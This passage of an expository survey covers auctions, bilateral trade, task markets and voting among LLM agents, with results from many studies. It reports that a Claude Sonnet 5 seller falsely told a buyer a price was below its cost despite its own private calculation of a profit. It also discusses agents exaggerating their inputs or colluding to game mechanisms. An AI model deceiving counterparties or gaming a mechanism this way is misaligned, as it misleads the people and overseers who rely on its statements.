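| Asked for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 | not reported |
| Asked what the others would do | $3.16 | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asked what the others expect of the agent | $3.16 | $3.87 | 9.1% |
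| Asked the agent to plan for one rejection | not tested | not tested | 7.8% |
| Told the agent to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 | about 19% |

The two helpful texts each gave the models a fact. The auction text explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, and the safety text for schools explained that a rejection only moves the application to the next choice. The harmful texts were mostly instructions to think more about things that don't matter when honesty is the dominant strategy. For example, even a risk-averse bidder should bid its value, but the instruction to be cautious made the models bid even lower. The two improvements in bidding are statistically significant when tested alone, but narrowly miss the usual threshold after correction for all twenty texts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

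An agent also has to decide whether to believe such advice. Google once wrongly told advertisers that bidding their true value was a dominant strategy in its advertising auction. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, falsely told GPT-4 bidders that the dominant strategy in a second-price auction was to bid half their value. The models bid badly at first, but tried other strategies once they saw the results. An agent that bids only once can't use earlier results to detect bad advice.

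Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 plans for key phrases and found that better bids did not come with better explanations. The text on why honesty is safe improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written under it repeated its point. When the prompt laid out the possible outcomes, the share of plans that mentioned the second-highest bid stayed at 33%. Asking for the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. The texts that clearly changed both the wording of the plans and the bids made the bids worse.

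When a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid that amount, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the two. An overseer can therefore use the plan to predict the bid, but can't tell from the plan whether a change to the prompt has improved the bidding. Keyword searches are crude, and the plans had a median length of 68 words, so the models' reasoning may have included more than they wrote.

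### Stronger models and misread rules

Most of these errors disappear in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that the sealed bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under the standard rules differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, which left the helpful texts nothing to improve. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

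One rewording of the rules made two of the models bid less truthfully. In the new version, a bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid by anyone else, and a bidder who bid more than this would win and pay that price. The auction was the same, and economists had devised this way of describing it to make it easier to see that truthful bidding is the best strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the original wording, but its bids were now off by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

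Sonnet 5's plans show that it mistook the auction for a first-price one. In 145 of them, mostly written under the new wording, it correctly derived the first-price equilibrium, in which each of n bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range should bid (n − 1)/n of its value, or two thirds with three bidders. A designer should therefore test the exact wording of the rules on each model that will bid, because a model's success under one description doesn't guarantee success under another.

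Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a similar auction with two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The auction outcomes showed no difference between the models, since the item went to the bidder who valued it most in each of 30 trials per model. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 8B's in only one.

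The sample is only two models from one family, on one hosting service. The efficient outcome was also easy to reach. The winner valued the item at 90, and in Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the next-highest value was 65. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, so all of them would have beaten an honest bid of 65. With values of 90 and 85, the same errors could have given the item to the wrong bidder.

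People and some language models make different bidding mistakes. In a September 2026 update to their study, Shah and colleagues compared five models with human results from seven auction formats. They reconstructed the human data from published summary statistics, so small differences mean little. In the second-price auction, 67% of human bids were above value and 6% below, whereas 81% of the GPT-4o bids that missed value by more than 2% were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid, as people do, although it bid slightly too low on average in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

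The sizes of the models' errors didn't match people's either, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash had trouble with the same auctions. Like people, they did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and worse in sealed-bid auctions than in clock auctions, where there were enough bids to compare. The small Llama 3 8B reversed the order. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in the sealed formats, but in the clock auctions it stated the dominant strategy without going through the price steps, so it recorded no bids. A designer can use the first three models to guess which of two auctions people will find harder, but not to predict what errors people will make.

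GPT-5-mini did worse when the item had the same value for every bidder and each saw only a noisy estimate of it. Its error in second-price auctions rose from 0.2% to 14.8%, though on only 30 bids. The proof that honest bidding is the best strategy doesn't apply there, because the others' bids carry information about what the item is worth. Subtasks are often like this. Suppose a job would cost any of three agents 5 credits, but they estimate 2, 4 and 9. If they bid their estimates, the agent that guessed 2 wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of 4, and loses 1. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The winner tends to be the agent that most underestimated the cost, so a careful bidder has to allow for that in its price.

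### Bidding for the next word

So far each auction has given an item or a job to one agent or divided a budget. Agents may also want to influence a text that they write together, for example a joint advertisement for an airline and a hotel. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose a *token auction* for this. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random. In the auction, each agent i supplies a model, whose probability for token t is p_i(t), and a bid b_i. The auction mixes the models in proportion to the bids,

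q(t) = Σ_i b_i p_i(t) / Σ_i b_i,

and draws the next token from q. It then repeats this for the following token.

Suppose the airline's model opens with "Fly" with probability 0.8 and "Stay" with probability 0.2, while the hotel's model has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, the probability of "Fly" is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1)/4 = 0.625.

A model doesn't put a money value on each mixture. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume only that an agent prefers one mixture to another if every token's probability is at least as close to the probability in the agent's own model and differs from it in the same direction. If the agent's model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, the agent prefers 70/30 to 80/20, but the assumption doesn't determine whether it prefers 80/20 or 50/50.

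They then require that an agent pays more exactly when it gets a mixture it prefers, and that whether a higher bid helps an agent doesn't depend on the other bids. They prove that any auction meeting both requirements is equivalent to one in which raising a bid never moves the mixture away from the bidder's own model. The formula above has this property, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, another natural way to combine models, does not. If two models both give a token 50% but differ on the other tokens, averaging logarithms with equal bids can raise that token to 56%, which neither agent wants.

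This property makes a second-price payment possible. Fix the random draw, for instance a number r between 0 and 1, and choose "Fly" if r is below q("Fly"). If r is 0.4, the airline gets "Fly" once it bids at least 0.75, so it pays 0.75 even though it bid 3. If r is 0.7, the word is "Stay" and the airline pays nothing. On average over all draws, agent i pays

z_i(b_i) = ½ ∫₀^{b_i} [‖q(b′) − p_i‖₁ − ‖q(b_i) − p_i‖₁] db′,

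where q(b′) is the mixture if the agent bids b′, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the differences over all tokens. (This is Novikov's version, which corrects a reversed sign.) The airline's average payment for this word is 0.45.

The incentive result covers the bids but not the models, which Dütting and colleagues assume the auctioneer knows. They consider it implausible that an agent could usefully misreport its probabilities to steer a whole text, but it is easy to do for a single word. If the airline supplied a model that always opens with "Fly", it could bid 1.4 and get the same 62.5% for an average payment of 0.26, exaggerating as coder A did. In the paper's demonstration, each agent's model was a prompt on a shared base model, so an agent could exaggerate by writing a more forceful prompt.

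The demonstration used a version of Google's Bard modified to expose its token probabilities. As the balance of bids shifted from an airline to a resort, the text named only the airline, then both, then only the resort. The results were worse for two competing hotels. When their bids were nearly equal, the mixture sometimes produced a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed.

Later proposals move the bidding away from single tokens. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that bidding on each token requires a lot of communication. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) points out that an advertiser could win every word of a sentence except its own brand name. Its mechanism instead chooses among whole replies, and every advertiser's best strategy is to report truthfully how much each reply is worth to it. In *Auctions with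 LLM Summaries* (2024), an ordinary auction sets the prominence of each advertisement, and a language model then writes the summary accordingly.

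## Trade between agents with private costs and values

In the auctions described so far, only one side of the deal had private information, because the company either sold its own tokens or bought work it was sure to need. Now suppose its planner wants a fraud filter, and another company's agent offers to write one. Only the planner knows the filter's value v to its company, and only the seller's agent knows the cost c of writing it. Trade is efficient whenever v is above c, but the planner gains by understating v and the seller's agent by overstating c.

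Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item who care only about their expected gain. The value and the cost are independent random numbers, and each can fall anywhere in its own range. If the two ranges overlap, no mechanism can meet all four of these requirements:

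- The item changes hands exactly when v is above c.
- Honest reporting is an equilibrium. (This is weaker than being strategy-proof, since honesty only has to be best if the other agent is honest too.)
- Taking part is voluntary, so an agent that knows its own value or cost never expects to lose by joining.
- The mechanism finances itself, with no money from outside.

The theorem also covers free haggling, where nobody reports a value. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a program could ask both agents for their private cost or value and play their equilibrium strategies for them. An agent that gained by lying to the program would also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Every haggling procedure therefore has an honest mechanism that gives the same results, and if no honest mechanism meets the requirements,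 no haggling procedure does either.

The condition on the ranges matters. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" meets all four requirements. A single price works here because trade is only worthwhile when the seller's cost is 1 and the buyer's value is 3.

### Why honesty costs more than the trade is worth

Let v and c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, measured in hundreds of credits. If the agents trade whenever v is above c, their total gain averages

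∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6.

The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* compares this with what it takes to keep both agents honest. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, because that is the chance that c is lower. A buyer whose value is slightly higher, v + Δ, could pretend that its value is v. It would then trade just as often and pay the same on average, and it would gain vΔ more than a buyer whose value really is v. An honest mechanism has to leave it at least that much better off. The buyer's expected gain U(v) therefore rises at rate v, so

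U(v) = U(0) + v²/2.

U(0) can't be negative if participation is voluntary, so the buyer must gain at least 1/6 on average. By the same argument, the seller must gain at least 1/6 too. Honest reporting therefore requires average gains of at least 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6.

The VCG mechanism shows where the money runs out. It charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each agent gets the whole gain of 0.5, and an outsider has to supply the missing 0.5. On average the outsider pays 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient, honest and voluntary mechanism can manage with less. For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is

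∫ (1 − F_b(t)) F_s(t) dt,

where F_b(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is below t, F_s(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and t runs from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost.

### The best result without a subsidy

Under the best voluntary mechanism without outside money, the agents in this example trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied achieves this. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the offer is 0.62 and the ask is 0.45, so they trade at about 0.53. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.45, the offer of 0.48 is below the ask of 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.15.

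The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d when it is positive, so the average gain is

∫_{1/4}^{1} d(1 − d) dd = 9/64,

or 84% of the full 1/6. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

| Rule | When the item changes hands | Average total gain | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | v is above c | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | An outsider adds 1/6 |
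| Best voluntary rule without a subsidy | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 1/8 = 0.125 | None |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | v is at least c + 1/2 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | The broker keeps 1/24 |

A fixed price that both agents can take or leave is a good choice for language models. It loses a little more of the gain from trade, but accepting whenever the price is favourable is a dominant strategy, so the agents don't have to work out an equilibrium. The last row shows the risk of letting a platform be the only broker, since the broker earns the most by blocking three quarters of the worthwhile trades.

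These limits apply to agents that play an equilibrium. If both agents named their true figures in the split-the-difference game, they would make every worthwhile trade, although each could have done better by shading its price. Better bargainers can therefore gain less in total from trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only a few steps ahead instead of playing an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite's description of the best mechanisms remains broadly right for such traders if the mechanism must still make honesty their best choice.

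Language models miss some worthwhile deals when both sides have private information. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, and even the strongest missed some of these deals. The model that opened most aggressively and then conceded step by step closed the most deals and took the largest share of the gains. As a buyer, a cautious model that conceded quickly closed the fewest deals and took the smallest share. Some models also accepted deals at a loss, which the theory assumes no agent would do.

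Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same failure in supply contracts. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, and those in the strongest tier never did. Only the buyer had private information, so the theorem did not rule out an efficient outcome. The nine models reached 95.4% of the largest possible gain, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium benchmark. If delay is costly, as the prompts stated, this slowness wasted between 21% and 34% of that gain.

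### What a scaffold's owner can change

The owner of a scaffold issues the credits, so it could run VCG and cover the deficit itself, which the theorem doesn't allow for. In the example, this subsidy is as large as the whole gain from trade. If credits buy tokens from a fixed pool, each new credit reduces what the others can buy, so the other agents pay the subsidy. If credits buy nothing, issuing them takes nothing from the other agents, but they also give agents no reason to be honest. A buyer and a seller can also abuse the subsidy by agreeing to report v = 1 and c = 0, which gets them 100 credits from the owner on every trade.

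The owner could instead order its agents to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient and honest mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some agents may expect to lose under them. In the example, suppose the owner runs VCG and charges each agent 1/12 per meeting, which covers the average deficit. Buyers still gain 1/12 on average, but a buyer whose value is below about 0.41 expects to lose, and so does a seller whose cost is above about 0.59.

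A company that owns both agents can accept this, since one agent's loss of credits is the other's gain. An agent that works for someone else would decline to trade whenever it expected to lose. Its principal might still commit to a long series of trades before knowing the individual values, because the series is profitable on average. The platform would then need a way to stop the agent from skipping trades it expects to lose on.

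Finally, the owner may be able to read v and c in the agents' contexts, the text each model takes as input, and order a trade whenever v exceeds c. This works only if the contexts contain those figures. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, note that market mechanisms work when agents can price their own costs accurately, and a coder may not be able to estimate how many tokens a module will take. Reading the contexts may also change what the agents write in them, because an agent that learns that its notes determine prices has the same reasons to exaggerate as when it reports a figure directly. On a marketplace, every company would also have to show the platform the highest price it is willing to pay.

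### Disclosing the figures to the agents

An owner that knows the seller's cost and the buyer's value could tell both agents, and the theorem would no longer apply because neither would have private information. One negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this looks attractive. A seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4, and a buyer run by GPT-5.1 had a value of 26.6. The seller wrote that 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6 at that price. The buyer believed the seller and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused that too, and they lost a trade that would have benefited both.

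Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models under different levels of disclosure. Separate copies of the same model played all the roles, and the prompts told every agent to maximize its own gain. In the *double auctions*, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price for one unit, without seeing the others' prices. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Under partial disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew every exact value and cost.

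| Model | Share of the largest possible gain, partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the total for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also lowered the total by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points in all six pairings where one model ran the buyers and another ran the sellers.

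The agents lost these gains by asking for too much. Under both levels of disclosure, the rules matched buyers with sellers so well that the pairs could have achieved more than 99% of the largest possible gain. But when exact figures were disclosed, sellers of every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers of nine models offered prices further below their values. Suppose a buyer's value is 80, a seller's cost is 40, and both know it. Any price in between benefits both, so the buyer may offer 45 while the seller asks for 75. They then fail to trade and lose a gain of 40. This failure can even be an equilibrium, because if the buyer offers 40 and the seller asks for 80, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A wider margin between value and cost leaves more room for such failures. In the auctions with the widest margins, full disclosure lowered the gains of nine models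 and left Claude Sonnet 5's unchanged.

Disclosure therefore removes the obstacle to trade in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but the agents still have to agree on how to divide the gain. An agent that doesn't know how much the other can concede has a reason to limit its demands, and it loses that reason when it learns the other's exact cost or value.

Disclosure helped more when the agents could exchange several offers. In bargaining over a single item, a buyer and a seller given partial disclosure learned only whether any price would benefit both. Disclosing exact figures raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% with a limit of four messages, and Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100% with a limit of six. Every agreement between a given buyer and seller creates the same total gain, so the higher agreement rates improved efficiency.

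The score used by Erdogan and colleagues also rewards equal splits. Both models did worse on it because one side often took nearly all of the gain. With only two messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers received 97.3% of the gain when they made the only offer and 0.4% when they could only respond to the buyer's offer. With six messages, full disclosure improved the score for seven of the ten models.

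In a third setting, two agents swapped goods they valued differently. Giving agents exact values instead of rankings raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the largest possible gain from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol had already found nearly the best swaps from the rankings, and it used the exact values to press for a larger share for itself. Where the agent that moved second had more room to profit at the other's expense, it gained 11 percentage points of the largest possible total and its partner lost 22.5. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

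An owner that has the exact values may get better results by proposing the trade itself than by giving those values to the agents. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models. Another copy of each model received the exact values, aimed for the largest total gain, and proposed a swap that both agents could accept or refuse. The results came close to the maximum. When agents with exact values negotiated directly on the same 30 markets, they did worse than agents that knew only the rankings. The proposer also had a different goal and different instructions, so the improvement is not due only to who held the information.

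All the agents ran at a low reasoning setting, and the double auction gave them no chance to learn from a failed trade. More reasoning or repeated play might reduce the losses. But some of the strongest models in the study were among those that lost most in the auctions, so a designer shouldn't assume that a more capable model will avoid these losses.

### Selling a task from agent to agent

According to *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the loss per trader from private information also shrinks to zero as the market grows. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs of this kind. Starting another agent takes few resources, so an owner may be able to create competition where there is none.

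Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, built a market for tasks with several steps. An agent buys the unfinished task in an auction, does one step, and sells the result to the next agent. Suppose a client pays 100 credits for a report, the research costs 10 and the writing costs 20. A writer can then pay up to 80 for good notes, and a researcher can pay up to 70 for the client's question. No planner has to assign the work, because the resale price tells each agent what its step is worth. An agent's profit is

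profit = final reward, if any + resale price − purchase price − cost of running the model.

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had proved that such a market can find the best sequence of steps. Their agents bid in second-price auctions, but the seller receives the highest bid. In one equilibrium, each agent bids the total future reward the group can expect if that agent takes the next step and the best agents take the later ones, so the highest bidder is always the right agent for the step.

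Like VCG in the trade between two agents, this design gives the seller more than it collects from the buyer, since the seller receives the highest bid and the buyer pays only the second-highest. A bidder far ahead of its rivals can also raise its bid without paying more, which makes the earlier steps look more valuable than they are. The design has bad equilibria as well as the good one. If two agents value a task at 1 and 2, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0, so the task goes to the agent that values it less.

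Chang and colleagues solved both problems by giving every agent a clone. Clones have equal values, so the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays what the seller receives. Competition from the clone also discourages extreme bids.

Gemp and colleagues object that the clones compete away all profit. The winner pays exactly what the task is worth to it, so a company gains nothing by entering its agent and would be foolish to supply the clone as well. The objection matters most on an open marketplace. It matters less when a single owner runs all the agents, because that owner can start as many clones as it likes and doesn't need any of them to make a profit.

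Gemp and colleagues therefore tested markets in which the rivals differ, using three auction formats:

| Format | The buyer pays | The seller receives | What happens with one bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | The highest bid | The platform pays the seller |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | The second-highest bid | The second-highest bid | The seller receives nothing |
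| First-price | Its own bid | That bid | The bidder cuts its bid almost to zero |

The first test was a simulated translation network. The direct link from French to English cost $0.50, the route through Spanish cost $0.02, and each completed translation earned $1. With one agent per link, the second-price format worked only because the platform paid as much as $0.88 for a single step. The other two formats failed because agents early in the chain couldn't resell their work for enough to cover their costs, so they dropped out. That left fewer buyers for the steps before theirs, and prices there fell too. With two or more agents of slightly different cost on each link, bids rose, payments passed back to agents earlier in the chain, and the market settled on the cheaper route without a subsidy.

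Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price format for their later tests because it balances the books and passes more money back along the chain than the credit-conserving one. Its drawback is that each agent has to decide how far below its value to bid. The language models didn't make that decision, partly because they are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success. Each agent paired a language model, whose weights stayed fixed, with a small neural network that learned in the market to estimate the task's value and bid a fraction of it. There were four ways of learning the fraction:

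- *Mirror descent* lowers the fraction after each win and raises it after each loss.
- *Thompson sampling* keeps a range of estimates of the lowest fraction that would win, and bids one drawn at random.
- The *Bayes-optimal* method uses the same estimates but picks the fraction with the highest expected profit.
- *PPO*, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the fraction according to whether the latest profit was above or below the agent's running average.

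With two bidders per link, only mirror descent and PPO kept the translation market going. Thompson sampling loses half its auctions even when its estimate is right, because half the random draws are too low. The Bayes-optimal method tends to bid low and lose, and it stops learning from these losses because it predicts them. With four bidders per link, all four methods succeeded. In the later markets with language models, competition reduced profits until even a winning bid earned less than the running average, so PPO kept lowering its bids when it should have raised them.

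Two of these markets answered questions from documents. In News Market, agents with access to four separate collections of invented documents competed to supply evidence, and a sales agent wrote the answer. In HotpotQA, ten agents each held one paragraph. Gemp and colleagues compared the markets, run with mirror descent, to a single agent that searched for evidence itself. The table gives the success rate and the cost per task in US cents.

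| Task | Market of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents | Single agent, same model | Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4%, 0.102¢ | 48.4%, 0.035¢ | 78.8%, 1.060¢ |
| HotpotQA | 85.0%, 0.344¢ | 84.8%, 0.042¢ | 91.2%, 1.677¢ |

On News Market, the cheap agents came close to the stronger model at a tenth of the cost, and participating agents made a profit. On HotpotQA, the market cost eight times as much as a single agent with the same model and did no better. With PPO, the success rates were only 40% and 58%. PPO set the bids on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Agents bid for the right to check or improve a solution, and another agent could outbid them to submit it. This market solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for a prompted controller that revised solutions about as often.

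These results don't show how much the auctions themselves contributed. In all three markets, a central language model first rated the candidates, and the bidding networks relied on its ratings. On the two document tasks, this model scored each agent from 0 to 10 on how useful its next step would be. The single agents had no such help. The central model also does part of the planning that the market was supposed to replace.

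It is still useful to know how much competition a first-price auction needs. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied agents that bid to answer a single prompt. In general, an equilibrium is sure to achieve only 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible total, because an agent that shades its bid too much can lose to a worse one. If the second-highest value is always at least a share α of the average highest value, the guarantee rises to

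1 − 1/e + α/e,

which is 82% for α = 1/2.

Competition helps less when it isn't always present. Suppose that, 90% of the time, at least m agents value the prompt at 90% or more of the average highest value. The guarantee then stays at 63% with m = 2, and rises to 74% with m = 4 and 84% with m = 16. These are worst cases for one auction, and Trivedi and colleagues found much smaller losses in simulations based on real models' answers. A platform with too few good bidders can enter its own model, which forces the others to bid at least what the prompt is worth to that model. None of this helps if the bidders agree to keep prices low.

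## Voting rules for collective decisions

Some decisions bind every agent in a group. Suppose the payment-page company's agents vote on whether a new module has a security hole, and on which of three payment providers to build the page around. The first vote pools the agents' judgements about a fact. The second has to settle a conflict between their preferences. The agents may agree about every fact and still want different providers, because one saves the planner work and another saves the coders work.

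*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most multi-agent systems that solve problems reach their answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus. The problems mostly come from benchmarks with known answers, so these votes pool judgements about which answer is correct.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains how a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

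P = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take five agents that are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, voting makes things worse, and five agents that are each right 30% of the time have a correct majority only 16% of the time.

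The chance that a majority is right also depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this chance as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is each agent's chance of being right and d is the margin in votes. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, a 5–0 majority is right 99% of the time, but a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one agent.

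Majority voting helps much less when the voters are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If five copies always erred together, their majority would be right only as often as one copy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for a branch of their code, which illustrates how alike copies can be.

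Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this with 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to accept or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. In their theory, each agent's vote depends on a component that all agents share and another that is its own, and ρ is the correlation that the shared component produces. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median ρ was 1.00, and a majority of three barely reduced the errors. For models from different families, ρ was about 0.6. However many agents vote, the majority's error rate can't fall below

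Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, that is 25%. So an unlimited number of such agents would do worse than five independent ones, which are wrong 16% of the time.

Another way to express the loss is as a number of effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

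k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) asked one model in three different ways to classify the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The last column of the table gives what the accuracy would have been if the errors had been independent.

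| Voters and task | Best single voter | Majority | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| Nine models, likeliest explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% | not reported |
| One model prompted in three ways, council speakers | 86.7% | 87.7% | about 94% |

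In the first row, the majority vote was more accurate than the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time, so a designer who doesn't know which model is best does better by taking the majority than by picking a model at random. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be cases where they read the sentences differently from people. That explanation is less plausible for the law questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of those questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

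A judge model can sometimes find a correct answer that the majority missed. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a majority vote among eight candidate answers was right 63.8% of the time. Choosing the judge's top-ranked answer instead raised accuracy to 69.0%, and combining the judge's ranking with the vote count raised it to about 71%. But where most candidates were correct, relying on the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

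The designer can also change how many votes a decision needs. Shipping a module with a security hole costs the company more than rechecking a sound one, so the company should require more than a bare majority to approve a module. Li and Hai set each group's threshold based on the cost of each mistake and the correlation between voters' errors. This reduced expected loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting, and more than four fifths of the improvement came from taking the costs into account.

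It is less clear whether agents should debate before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, in one model of how agents update their beliefs, debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. Majority voting would then account for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. The proof relies on a symmetry condition that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this result alongside a rival theory in which debate can beat voting, and both may be right about different models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gained little over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but gained steadily with the newer Qwen3-4B.

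### Evidence split among the agents

A vote counts agents' conclusions but discards their reasons. Suppose four agents must choose between two database libraries, X and Y. All four know the same two facts in favour of X, and each also knows one fact in favour of Y that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, all four vote for X because each knows more facts in its favour, although together they know four facts in favour of Y and only two in favour of X.

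Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study human groups, and a later meta-analysis found that such groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

Anthropic ran a version of this in which groups of four Claude agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. A majority of the group chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could reason from the evidence but either failed to share it or gave it too little weight when another agent did. Most models did worse than a coin toss because the evidence that every agent had favoured the wrong option. For these models, p in the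 jury theorem is below one half, so adding voters would not help.

An owner who can fit all the evidence into one agent's context should let that agent decide instead of holding a vote. If the evidence is too long, or belongs to several companies, it probably helps to have each agent list what it alone knows before any of them states a preference. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models will need less of this help, though even its groups did much worse than one informed agent.

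### Overstated confidence

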